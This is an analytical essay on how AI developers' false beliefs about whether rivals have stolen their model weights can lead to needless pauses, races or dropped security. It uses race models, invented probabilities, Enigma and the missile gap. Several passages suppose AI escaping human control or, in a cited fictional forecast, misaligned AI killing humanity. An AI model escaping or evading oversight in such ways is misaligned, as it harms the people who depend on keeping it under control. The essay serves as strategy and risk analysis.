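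Levin's claim about computing power can also be checked. If X puts a share *f* of its computing power into safety and its progress slows in proportion, its 8 months become 8 / (1 − *f*) months. Setting this equal to the time available gives the largest share X can put into safety without arriving after Y.

| | Months X can count on | Largest share for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Levin's figures, no theft | 17 | 53% |
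| Levin's figures, theft | 5 | None |
| Both steps counted, no theft | 22 | 64% |
| Both steps counted, theft | 10 | 20% |

These results depend heavily on Y's computing power. On Levin's middle estimates, Y would need 40 months even with the stolen weights, and X could put 80% of its computing power into safety without losing. If Y had half as much computing power as X instead of a fifth, Y would need 16 months, and X could put only 50% into safety. If they had equal amounts, X couldn't put any into safety without losing. The example also assumes that a fifth of the computing power means a fifth of the speed. Y's disadvantage would be smaller if slow experiments or a shortage of good researchers held both sides back.

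The low ends of the ranges may also be too pessimistic. If Y's steps take only 5 months each because the work is easy, it should be easy for X too, and X would keep its fivefold advantage. The danger is greatest if Y has found better methods that X doesn't know about.

In Levin's version, X knows that Y has its weights. X would be wrongly assuming secrecy if it didn't know this, and so planned to take 22 months to reach superintelligence and put 64% of its computing power into safety. In the cautious case, Y reaches superintelligence after 10 months, a year before X. In the middle case, Y needs 40 months, so X finishes 18 months ahead and its mistake does no harm. The harm from this error therefore depends at least as much on the rival's supply of chips as on the theft.

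### When slowing down is right anyway

The mistake does harm only if the rival can use what it stole. Anthropic says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient for developing frontier models. Habryka likewise expects computing power to matter more than weights or algorithms. A rival short of chips would therefore close much less of the gap by stealing a model.

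For the developer to lose ground by pausing, the rival also has to press ahead. An intelligence service might keep a stolen model to itself, because every engineer it told could reveal the theft. The rival's leaders might also slow down because they fear losing control of a more powerful system. The developer can't count on either, but it should allow for both when estimating what it would lose by pausing.

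Finally, falling behind has to be worse than skipping the safety work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that any superintelligent system built in a hurry has a 40% chance of escaping human control, whoever builds it. The risk is then 40% whether the developer races and wins or slows down and loses to a hurrying rival. Slowing down doesn't make an AI takeover more likely, and would make it less likely if the rival adopted even some of the developer's safety methods. But it does change who controls the system in the other 60% of cases. A planner who cares mainly about keeping a rival state from dominating will consider that a very large loss. Someone who cares mainly about misaligned AI may accept that loss, and would then be right to slow down even with no lead.

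The roadmap for Plan C describes an extreme form of this policy called "self immolation", in which a responsible company stops improving its models and lets others overtake it. The company can then put everything into safety research and offer the results to whoever is ahead. Its sacrifice also shows governments and competitors that its fears are sincere. The main objection is that competitors might not use the methods they are given. According to the roadmap, this is plausible, but it is also a convenient thing for a leading company to believe. The roadmap describes chief executives as very unlikely to choose this option.

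Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, whether or not it has a lead, partly to show China that it is serious, and try hard to negotiate a slowdown. Only if that failed, and China seemed determined to race, would the United States resume development, going as slowly as it could without losing. A hidden theft would do little harm to the case for the initial pause, but it could ruin the second stage, because the United States would need to know how close China was to judge how slowly it could go.

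Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disagrees with Lifland about pausing. He supports slowing down but calls a halt infeasible and undesirable, in part because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. A developer that shares this view has more to lose from wrongly assuming its model is secret than one that shares Lifland's, because it would accept slowing down only while it stays ahead.

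### Plans that assumed security would hold

In 2026, Habryka described how this assumption had affected people he knew. Anthropic had published a policy under which it would pause if its security fell too far behind its models' capabilities. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him that the company aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and would pause if it could not. He said he thought that level of security was unachievable.

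Habryka also said that people had often told him it was very important to beat China. He would answer that China would simply steal the weights of any really powerful model. They would reply that Anthropic had committed to preventing that, and that OpenAI surely wouldn't let its weights be stolen either. Habryka believes this confidence led many people into substantial strategic mistakes, and that some would have chosen differently if they had known how hard it is to stop a state from stealing weights.

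This is one critic's memory of private conversations, and it supports what he was arguing at the time. It doesn't show that any company set its pace on the assumption of secrecy. But Anthropic's admission in August 2026 about the limits of its safeguards suggests he was right about the security. The people he describes also made a slightly different mistake from the developer that pauses too long. They justified building the model quickly by assuming it would stay secret, and if a rival can steal it, the hurry may help the rival most.

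In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a LessWrong post from December, Harjas (2026) argues that American labs should not push the frontier until they can protect what they build from state hackers. If they build a superhuman automated researcher first, a theft could erase the American lead at the worst possible moment, leaving no extra time for safety work. As evidence of poor security, Harjas mentions that the security startup Hacktron broke into OpenAI in July by taking control of two employee accounts.

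Taking over two accounts is much easier than copying a frontier model's weights unnoticed, although a capable state would also try much harder than a startup. A bigger problem for the proposal is that security of that standard would take years to build, and the measured lead is a few months. If Chinese companies kept advancing on their own, a lab that waited would lose its lead to open competition instead of theft. Harjas's advice works best if Chinese progress depends mostly on American models, because the Americans could then wait without being overtaken. It also suits anyone who would rather nobody built an automated researcher yet. Waiting would do less for a single company if its American competitors kept going, since a thief could steal from them instead.

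### When the developer notices the theft

*AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes what changes when a developer knows its model has been stolen. China steals the weights of Agent-2, the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. An AI system monitoring the company's network traffic detects an unusual transfer. OpenBrain tells the White House, which adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorises cyberattacks against the Chinese project.

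Later in the story, OpenBrain finds signs that a more advanced model is misaligned and has to decide whether to slow down. Its leaders believe China is about two months behind, so they know a long pause could lose them the lead. In one ending they continue, and misaligned AI eventually kills humanity. In the other they slow down, and the US government gives the company other American firms' computing power to help it stay ahead.

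In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders know their model was stolen, so they don't wrongly assume secrecy, but the theft still leaves them very little time. Knowing about it doesn't ensure a good decision, since the ending in which they race is the disastrous one. If the monitoring system had missed the transfer, they might have believed their lead was much longer and been more willing to slow down. Because misaligned AI is the greatest danger in this story, the mistake could even have saved them. The scenario is invented, so it can't show how likely a company is to notice a theft.

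### Germany's trust in Enigma

Germany made a similar mistake about its codes in the Second World War. The German navy directed its submarines with messages enciphered on the Enigma machine, and British codebreakers read many of them. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarines, became suspicious more than once. In September 1941 a British submarine appeared at a remote bay in the Cape Verde islands where German submarines had arranged to meet. Erhard Maertens, the head of naval communications, investigated and reported that the enemy did not appear to have broken the cipher. Early in 1943, when convoys kept steering around waiting submarines, another inquiry concluded that Enigma was secure and that the enemy's knowledge came mainly from airborne radar.

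R. A. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* (2006) explains why the Germans stayed confident in Enigma. They reasoned that the machine had too many possible settings for anyone to try them all. The codebreakers didn't need to, because they could exploit captured documents, predictable phrases and operators' mistakes. The British also protected their secret with cover stories, such as sending a plane to "discover" a convoy they already knew about so that the convoy's crews would blame the plane. Maertens was also judging a system that his own service ran.

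The investigators also tended to explain suspicious incidents one at a time. Suppose they first put the chance of a broken cipher at 1 in 1,000, and each incident was 20 times as likely if the cipher was broken as if it was safe. One incident would raise the chance to only about 2%, so they could reasonably blame radar. A second independent incident would raise it to about 29%, and a third to about 89%. Investigators who went back to 1 in 1,000 for each new incident would never get past about 2%. An AI company could make the same mistake with a series of odd log entries that each have a plausible innocent explanation.

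F. H. Hinsley, who worked at Britain's codebreaking centre, Bletchley Park, and later wrote the official history of British intelligence in the war, estimated that its codebreaking shortened the war by at least two years. Nobody can check this estimate, and it covers other ciphers as well as Enigma. A change to Enigma in 1942 gives more direct evidence of what Germany could have saved. That February, the German navy gave its Atlantic submarines a version with a fourth rotor, and the British could read almost none of their messages until December. The navy made this change even though its own inquiry had found the cipher secure.

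Changing a cipher protects every message sent afterwards, but a developer can't change weights that a rival has already copied, so it can only protect the next model. Germany also had more evidence than a developer is likely to get. The British had to act on the messages they read, by moving convoys and attacking submarines, and each action risked revealing that they were reading them. A rival could use a stolen model in its own research for years without the developer seeing any effect.

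The history of Enigma shows that repeated inquiries can reach the wrong answer, but it can't be used to estimate how often they do, because Enigma is famous for having failed. No enemy is known to have broken SIGABA, the main American cipher machine of the Second World War, so the Americans who trusted it were right.

Britain made the same mistake with one of its own naval ciphers, which the Germans read for much of 1942 and early 1943. The British found out largely by reading German messages and replaced the cipher in June 1943. An AI company would have to rely on its government to intercept messages showing that its model had been stolen.

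## How wrongly assuming theft can start a needless race

A developer that wrongly assumes theft still has its lead but acts as if the lead were gone. One response is to race, which means training the next model as fast as possible and cutting back on testing. A theft alone doesn't justify this. The argument for racing has five premises:

1. The rival has the model.
2. The rival has enough computing power to make serious use of it.
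3. The rival will use it to pull ahead.
4. Speeding up helps the developer more than the lost safety work harms it.
5. The rival will not steal the next model too.

If any of them is false, the theft is no reason to race. The developer may still have other reasons, such as a rival catching up through its own research.

### Why even a proven theft may not be enough

In the earlier invented break-even example, racing became the better policy once theft was more than about 55% likely. That example assumed that a rival with a copy would use it and that the developer could keep its next model secret. Suppose instead that a rival with a copy has an 80% chance of having enough computing power, an 80% chance of then using the model to pull ahead, and a 50% chance of failing to steal the next one. All three conditions then hold after only 32% of thefts (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5).

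If needless racing causes the developer the same 30 points of regret whichever condition fails, the 55% threshold applies to the chance that a theft has happened and all three conditions hold. For a developer with a 26% suspicion of theft, that chance is about 8%. Proof of theft raises it only to 32%, so slowing down is still the better policy. Proof would justify racing if the three conditions were each at least 82% likely. The sizes of the two regrets already reflect the trade-off between speed and safety.

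### Whether the rival can use the model to pull ahead

Developers and governments may act on weak evidence of theft. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the mere belief that an adversary is months from a breakthrough can destabilise international order, because rivals act on rumours.

In the exchange with Levin described earlier, Habryka argued that a smaller thief would need hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power to do much harm with a stolen model, and would struggle to buy it secretly. Another participant objected that someone could get the recipe for a biological weapon from a model using very little computing power. That risk is a strong reason to prevent theft, but it does little to justify racing after a theft, since training a better model sooner does not take the recipe back. The same participant's second objection gives more support to racing. A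 model that can nearly automate AI research might find ways to train strong models with far fewer chips, so a shortage of chips would hold the thief back less.

A thief also needs skilled staff. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that competitors could always catch up by stealing weights if they are good enough at using and improving the model, and that AI systems may themselves supply some of this skill.

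A stolen copy brings a rival level with the version it copied, but the rival has to train something better to pull ahead. Still, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of when states deploy a technology before learning to control its risks, suggests that catching up can matter a great deal. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the country behind is not very capable, that country uses the risky technology only if it catches up, which it could do through theft.

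Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead is worth much. People who favour racing usually expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. But that may require a very large lead, such as being at capability level 30 while everyone else is at level 15. If so, a rival that used stolen weights to get one level ahead would not dominate anyone, and a developer that raced to regain a one-level lead would not gain much either.

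### What racing costs in safety work

If racing doubles the speed of AI development, each generation of models is the latest for only half as long, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Researchers then have half as much time to study it and use it for safety research before something more dangerous replaces it. Racing also makes safety tests less useful, because a test that finds a model dangerous helps only if the developer is willing to stop, and racing makes developers less willing. Some dangers, such as a war to prevent a rival from getting advanced AI, call for laws and agreements that take time however fast the technology moves.

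The main counterargument is that safety research goes faster with better models to study and to use as researchers, which is also the reason for the late pause in Plan C. This is a good reason not to stop too early, but a weaker reason to race, because racing also shortens the time available with the most useful models.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a payoff table to model two countries deciding whether to race. To reflect the risks, they lower each country's payoff when both race from 2 to 1. But a country that holds back while the other races gets 0, so racing is still the better response to a rival that races. They are unsure whether racing would be the right response in practice, partly because human extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. Their case against racing depends more on the claim that countries can influence whether their rivals race.

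A developer that thinks it has lost its lead may also misjudge the trade-off between speed and safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a game chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A game is very different from running an AI company, but the pressure is of the same kind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who cannot accept lagging behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI. A false belief in theft could put this pressure on a developer that is actually well ahead.

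### One-time theft and continuing access

Racing makes sense only if the developer can keep the lead it gains. Suppose the developer can finish its next model in 12 months with careful testing, or in 6 if it races. A rival with a copy of the current model would need 15 months to build an equally good successor by itself. But if the rival has continuing access, it can copy the developer's new model one month after training ends.

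| | Developer takes 12 months | Developer takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Rival copied only the current model | 3 months ahead | 9 months ahead |
| Rival can copy every new model | 1 month ahead | 1 month ahead |

Racing adds six months to the developer's lead if the theft happened only once. If the thief still has access, the lead doesn't grow, and both sides get a more powerful and less tested model six months sooner.

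Speed can still matter when the rival has continuing access, if the rival is strong enough to overtake without copying. If the rival needed only 10 months to build the model itself, a developer that took 12 would end up two months behind. Finishing in nine months would put the developer one month ahead. Finishing in six would not increase that lead, because the rival would copy the new model a month later.

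The developer usually doesn't know which kind of theft it faces, but a developer that has lost one model is more likely to lose the next. In an example with 1,000 developers, half have weak security and half have strong security. A rival state has a 50% chance of stealing each model from a weak developer and a 2% chance from a strong one. It then steals the current model from 260 of them (250 weak and 10 strong), which is the same 26% as before. About 125 of these 260, or 48%, lose the next model too. Among the 740 that kept the current model secret, only about 18% lose the next one. So if a developer suspects theft because its security is poor, it should also be less confident that racing will gain it anything.

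The problem is worse when the theft is only suspected. A developer that catches a thief may learn how the thief got in and close that route, but one that only suspects a theft doesn't know which route to close. Suspicion therefore strengthens one premise and weakens another, whereas proof strengthens two.

*AI 2027* shows what a one-time theft might look like. After China steals Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres. The next model takes up about 10 terabytes, so copying it out would take more than three months. That gives OpenBrain some reason to think it can keep a new lead. One person who commented on a draft later guessed that China would probably have stolen the full weights again, partly because models may become smaller and easier to compress.

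### Whether better security encourages racing

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that protecting model weights could make a race more intense. If the loser can steal the winner's model, winning is worth less and losing is less bad, so better security gives a country more incentive to win. The post presents this as one plausible effect and does not claim that security is harmful overall.

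By the same reasoning, a developer that expects a rival to keep stealing its models should race less. Those who argue that theft is a reason to race conclude the opposite because they assume the thefts will stop.

Another post on the forum argues that in the extreme case, where anybody could steal any model, nobody would pay to train one, except perhaps as charity. It also notes that OpenAI had just raised $40 billion, although states could almost certainly steal its models. One likely explanation is that AI companies earn money from customers, and a copy inside a foreign intelligence service takes few customers away. Fear of state theft would then discourage a government seeking a military lead more than a company seeking revenue.

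Habryka agrees that weak protection discourages a sprint, but he thinks uncertainty about a rival matters more. Suppose two equally strong developers each see a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, both will speed up. They could relax if each knew what the other had, much as nuclear powers can if they know the size of each other's arsenals. Habryka guesses that it would be best for the major nations to have access to one another's models.

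Levin replied that AI models differ from warheads. Counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any more of its own, whereas getting access to a rival's model may. Warheads are of little help in building more warheads, but a good model can speed up AI research. And a country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, while one that stops improving its AI may give its rival a huge advantage. Habryka accepted that putting more of the world's resources into AI research with the most advanced model would be very dangerous.

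Another participant thought the important question was when strong security would arrive. In their example, a company with weak security trains a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China immediately steals it. The US government then secures the company, but China's research has also sped up, so the United States races to stay ahead. If security had been strong from the start, the United States would have had a larger lead and a better bargaining position. Racing helps most in cases like this one, where a single theft is followed by good security.

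The reply is convincing if strong security can arrive before the model that transforms AI research. If it can't, as Habryka expects, his view is stronger. But neither his argument nor his example of two equally strong developers shows that a developer should race because it suspects theft. Habryka is worried about a model that a rival has built itself and kept secret, which could be much better than anyone thinks, whereas a developer that suspects theft knows how good the missing model is.

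### Two models of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

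A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

What a team knows affects how much safety it gives up:

- **Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own.** If a team lowers *s* by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the gain is *εse*/*µ*. The cost is the extra risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is *ε*/*n*. The two balance at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that is more than 1.
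- **Each team knows only its own capability.** Weak teams take the most risk, because they need it most. A team with capability *x* chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.
- **Every team knows every capability.** Only the leader's advantage over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The runner-up can win only with a safety level below *s* − Δ, which it values at *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The leader is safe from this challenge if *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so it chooses that level, again up to 1.

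The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| Maximum capability and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The risk is lowest in every row when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. If they already know their own, learning their rival's raises the risk in the middle row, where a close race tempts the leader to cut corners. It lowers the risk in the bottom row, where losing matters less to the teams.

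The model can also show how much risk a false suspicion of theft adds. Suppose enmity is 1 and a developer leads by 0.6, but a theft would have cut its lead to 0.1. If the developer believes its AI model is secret, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and accepts a 40% risk of disaster. If it believes a rival has the AI model, it chooses 0.1 and accepts a 90% risk. When nobody has stolen anything, the false suspicion raises the risk by 50 percentage points, even though the developer would have won the race anyway.

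The opposite mistake harms this developer less. If a rival has the model and the developer still chooses 0.6, the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.5. The developer then gets 0 instead of the 0.1 it would have got by racing. So *F* = 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and *S* = 0.1 − 0 = 0.1, and the break-even probability of theft is 0.5/0.6, or 83%. This threshold is so high because winning a very close race at a 90% risk of disaster is hardly better than losing. At an enmity of 0.5, the developer would do better to choose complete safety even if theft were certain. The rival would win with a safety level just under 0.9, which the developer would value at about 0.45, while racing would get it only 0.2. A planner who regards a rival's victory as worse than a disaster would reject these results, but the race model does not cover that case.

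*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model, so the country with the higher score no longer always wins. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead matters. A country whose score is 0.1 higher wins 52% of the time when decisiveness is 1, 65% when it is 6 and 88% when it is 20. Risk generally rises with decisiveness, because cutting corners then raises the chance of winning by more.

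Emery-Xu and colleagues find that countries compete less when they learn their capabilities are far apart, but cut corners when they learn they are close. In their main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect decisiveness to be low early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work, and high near the end.

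A developer that only suspects theft knows its own capability but not the rival's. If it overestimates the rival, it will put too much into speed, a danger that Emery-Xu and colleagues mention. Learning the truth could reduce the danger or increase it. A developer that learns its model is still secret can relax, but one that learns a capable rival has a copy knows the race is close, which is when it is most tempted to cut corners. Neither of the race models includes theft, however. Both draw the two sides' capabilities independently, whereas a theft brings the thief's capability up towards the developer's, so a close race is more likely after a theft than the models' averages suggest.

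Both models conflict with Habryka's view that two rivals who know they are level will race less than two who are unsure. In the models, knowing that the race is level is especially dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the space race, in which the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 led President Eisenhower to speed up an American satellite programme that he had not treated as urgent. When they find that openness reduces risk, it is mostly because some countries discover a large gap.

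Neither model lets rivals make agreements, so the conflict is smaller if they can. Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which two firms watch and respond to each other's progress, gives Habryka some support. The firms see each other's internal capabilities only after a delay, and Gan summarises the result as showing that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. For one developer deciding alone, though, this is a reason to find out more about a suspected theft rather than treat it as fact, especially while the race is still far from decided.

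### The missile gap

The United States once greatly overestimated a rival's arsenal. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and it launched the first satellites a few weeks later. Many Americans came to fear a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. According to a CIA (1975) history, the dispute over this gap arose because American intelligence was missing a huge amount of information, which it obtained only in late 1961.

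US intelligence agencies forecast the following numbers of Soviet ICBMs on launchers. The forecasts come from the estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the State Department later published.

| | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 |

In September 1961, new intelligence led the agencies to cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers (*Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). The Air Force still believed there were about 50. The true number was four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, so the joint forecast for mid-1961 had been 35 to 50 times too high. By then, the United States had 40, Emery-Xu and colleagues report.

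The United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, Secretary of Defense McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missile launchers, 656 launchers on Polaris submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat this build-up as an example of a country racing because it wrongly believed it was behind.

The false gap explains only part of the missile buildup. McNamara took office in January 1961 and recalled, in an interview held by the National Security Archive, that he needed about three weeks to learn that the Air Force's claim of Soviet superiority was wrong. Most of the missiles came after that. In the 1967 speech, he said the United States had to plan for a "worst plausible case" and keep enough weapons to destroy an attacker whatever the Soviet Union intended. Still, President Johnson said the same year that satellite photographs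 had shown American guesses to be far off, and that the country had built things it didn't need.

American intelligence also made the opposite error. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that after expecting a missile gap for about three years, the United States underestimated Soviet deployments for much longer. Correcting for one error can lead to the other, so a developer embarrassed by a false alarm about theft might be too slow to believe the next report.

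The missile gap was a mistake about how many weapons a rival had built, not about theft, but its causes could easily apply to an AI company. Greg Thielmann explains in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that early estimates gave the number of missiles the Soviet Union could build, and readers took this as the number it would build. Similarly, when a security review finds that a state could steal a model, readers can easily take this to mean that a state has stolen it. Thielmann also notes that the Air Force benefited from high estimates of the threat. People at an AI company who already want to train the next model quickly would likewise benefit if others believed a rival had the current one.

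The error could be more harmful in AI. Extra American missiles were expensive, but they did not add to the Soviet arsenal, whereas a developer that races also improves its rival's models if the rival has continuing access. The error may also be harder to discover. Satellites eventually settled the argument about Soviet missiles because launchers were large enough to photograph, but they cannot show that nobody has copied a file, so a developer that races on a false suspicion may never find out that it was false.

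## How wrongly assuming theft can lead a developer to give up on protection

Besides racing, a developer that wrongly believes its model was stolen may stop guarding it, because security costs money and slows researchers down. But even after a real theft, there is reason to keep up protection. The developer keeps making new models, several kinds of thieves may want them, and the weights are only part of what there is to steal. Giving up protection would be reasonable for a single secret that one enemy wanted and now knows.

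### "They have it already"

The argument for giving up on protection holds only if the rival really has the model and would gain little by stealing the next one. It also requires that no other thief matters, that the developer has no other secrets worth keeping, and that better security wouldn't change the outcome.

A past theft does not make the next model less valuable to a thief. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, considers a company that privately uses a model to make its AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal that model and, if it had enough computing power, speed up its own research. It would want the model almost as much even if it already had a copy of last year's.

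Theft by one state also doesn't give everyone access to the weights. The thief might sell them to other states, perhaps for more than $100 million, but Banerjee doubts that they would be worth much when open-weight models are only months behind. Publishing them would harm the state diplomatically, because the developer could recognise its own model, for example by training it beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. A state therefore has good reasons to keep its copy to itself. Criminals and terrorists would still have to steal the weights themselves, and a developer that relaxed its security because it believed China already had them would make that easier.

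The developer's methods may still be secret too, because the weights reveal little about them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), by the founders of the American AI and national security company Gladstone AI, reports researchers' claims that a single insight could make training ten times more efficient and take ten minutes to explain. At the average rate, a tenfold gain takes more than two years, so insights that large are probably rare. But Harris and Harris have good reason to worry that insights could leak through conversations as well as files. Code and private training data can also stay secret after the weights are stolen.

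A developer that wrongly assumes its model was stolen, and so stops protecting it, can make a real theft more likely. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 26% chance that a rival has its model. If the model is still secret, the rival has a 10% chance of stealing it over the next year with the present security and a 60% chance without it. The overall chance that the rival has the model by the end of the year is then about 33% if the developer keeps the security and 70% if it drops it. If the developer also switched off its alarms, it would probably never find out about the theft.

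### How much protection is worth buying

A developer should keep adding protection as long as the fall in the chance of a new theft, multiplied by the harm of that theft, exceeds the cost. Write *q*₀ for the chance of a new theft without a security measure, *q*₁ for the chance with it, *H* for the harm and *C* for the cost. The measure is worth buying if

(*q*₀ − *q*₁) × *H* > *C*

The harm includes only the advantage that the new theft adds to what the thieves already have, and the cost includes both money and lost research time. The next table uses invented numbers to apply the rule to a measure whose cost is 5 points of loss.

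| What the measure protects | Chance of a new theft, without and with it | Harm | Benefit | Worth 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next model, when the earlier thief has lost access | 50%, 30% | 60 | 12 | Yes |
| The next model, when the thief has a way in that the measure does not close | 95%, 92% | 60 | 1.8 | No |
| A model that open models will match within weeks | 50%, 30% | 10 | 2 | No |
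| A model that can automate AI research, when the thief has a way in that the measure does not close | 95%, 92% | 400 | 12 | Yes |

For the current model, the developer has to multiply the benefit of a security measure by the chance that the rival doesn't already have the model. If the developer thinks theft is 26% likely, a benefit of 12 falls to about 9, which is still more than the measure's cost of 5. The developer would have to think theft was more than 58% likely before the measure stopped being worth its cost for the current model alone. Most security measures also protect the next model, which is a reason to keep them even after a proven theft.

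The argument for giving up is strongest in the second and third rows, where a rival has a trusted employee on the inside or has tampered with the hardware. More defenses against outside attackers do little in those cases, and the developer would do better to look for how the rival gets in. Harris and Harris also recommend having more computing power than the thief, because a model can perform better with more computing power to work on each problem.

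It isn't worth spending much to protect a model that open-weight models will soon match. A developer could reasonably give its older public models ordinary protection and spend more on protecting the ones it hasn't released. But it should be careful about judging each theft separately. A rival that steals every model with a short-lived advantage may gain little each time but never fall behind, so the developer could lose its whole lead through thefts that each seemed too minor to prevent.

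Judging each security measure separately can be misleading too. Suppose a thief has two independent ways in, each with a 90% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 99%. Closing one lowers this only to 90%, which may not seem worthwhile, but closing both lowers it to zero. A developer that rejected the first measure because it achieved so little would never get to the second, so it should also consider the two together.

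### Assuming a breach in order to protect more

Computer security specialists often start from a similar presumption and reach the opposite conclusion. Companies traditionally put strong defences around their networks and trusted whoever was inside. *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2020, describes an alternative in which a company assumes that an attacker may already be on its network. The company therefore doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside. It checks the user and the device each time, grants only the access needed for the task, and keeps watching for suspicious behaviour. The US National Security Agency calls the underlying principle "assume breach".

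Some of the security plans on Anthropic's policy page (2026), first published in October 2024, follow the same principle. More than one person would have to authorise access to the weights, access would be temporary, and fake weights would bait intruders. The bait is useful only if someone might get in but hasn't yet taken the real weights.

The conclusions differ because getting into a network is only the start of a theft. An intruder still has to find the weights, get permission to read them and move an enormous file out without being stopped. If an intruder has to get past four independent barriers and each stops 40% of attempts, only about 13% of attempts succeed. The barriers would stop far fewer attempts if one stolen administrator password opened all four. NIST accordingly lists stolen passwords and malicious insiders among the threats that remain.

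A developer that wrongly assumes a breach loses only some money and convenience. It also gets better alarms, so it is more likely to learn whether anyone has stolen the model.

### When a developer doubts that it can stop a state

A developer can drop a security goal without believing that anyone has stolen its model. It may have decided that stopping a determined state would cost too much, a judgement about future attacks that could be correct even if all its models are still secret. Anthropic made this kind of change in February 2026, when it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks.

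| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Protection against thieves who don't work for a state | Required for models above certain capability levels | Anthropic will maintain or improve it |
| Protection against state thieves | Required once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress | Recommended for the whole industry, with no promise to do it alone |
| If protection falls short | An implied promise to pause | No such promise |

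Anthropic also said in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that it expected models that could dramatically speed up AI progress to need more than protection against state thieves. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it promised "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers, and central records of its AI development that AI systems would search for security threats. It had launched the moonshot projects by April. In version 3.4, which took effect in July, Anthropic kept the same division between its own plans and its recommendations, and it still lists preventing theft as a goal.

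Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued that making theft difficult for the best-resourced states would take "extreme" measures. Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* quotes him as saying that these seemed "incompatible in any near term with being a high-velocity AI development company". Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down almost as much to work on security. He expected some competitors to treat it as an opportunity if Anthropic paused alone.

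Karnofsky gave two other reasons. The old policy put pressure on Anthropic to find that its models were not very capable, because a finding that they were could have forced it to pause. He also worried that the company had focused too much on protecting weights and too little on duller improvements that would help against many threats. He still considered weight security extremely important.

In terms of the rule above, Karnofsky mainly claims that *C* is very large. He doesn't claim that a rival already has the weights, and his reasoning doesn't justify dropping cheaper protection. The evidence Anthropic (2026) gave for the change is weaker than it might seem. It cited RAND's judgement that level 5, the highest security level, was "currently not possible", but the protection it moved into its recommendations corresponds roughly to level 4. RAND's statement doesn't establish that level 4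 was also out of reach within two years, though it may have been.

Developers sometimes fail to protect their models even when protection is feasible. Transformer describes a flaw that let outsiders recover the hidden reasoning of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That reasoning is useful for distillation. Researchers reported the flaw in May 2026, and according to Transformer the companies had done nothing about it by August.

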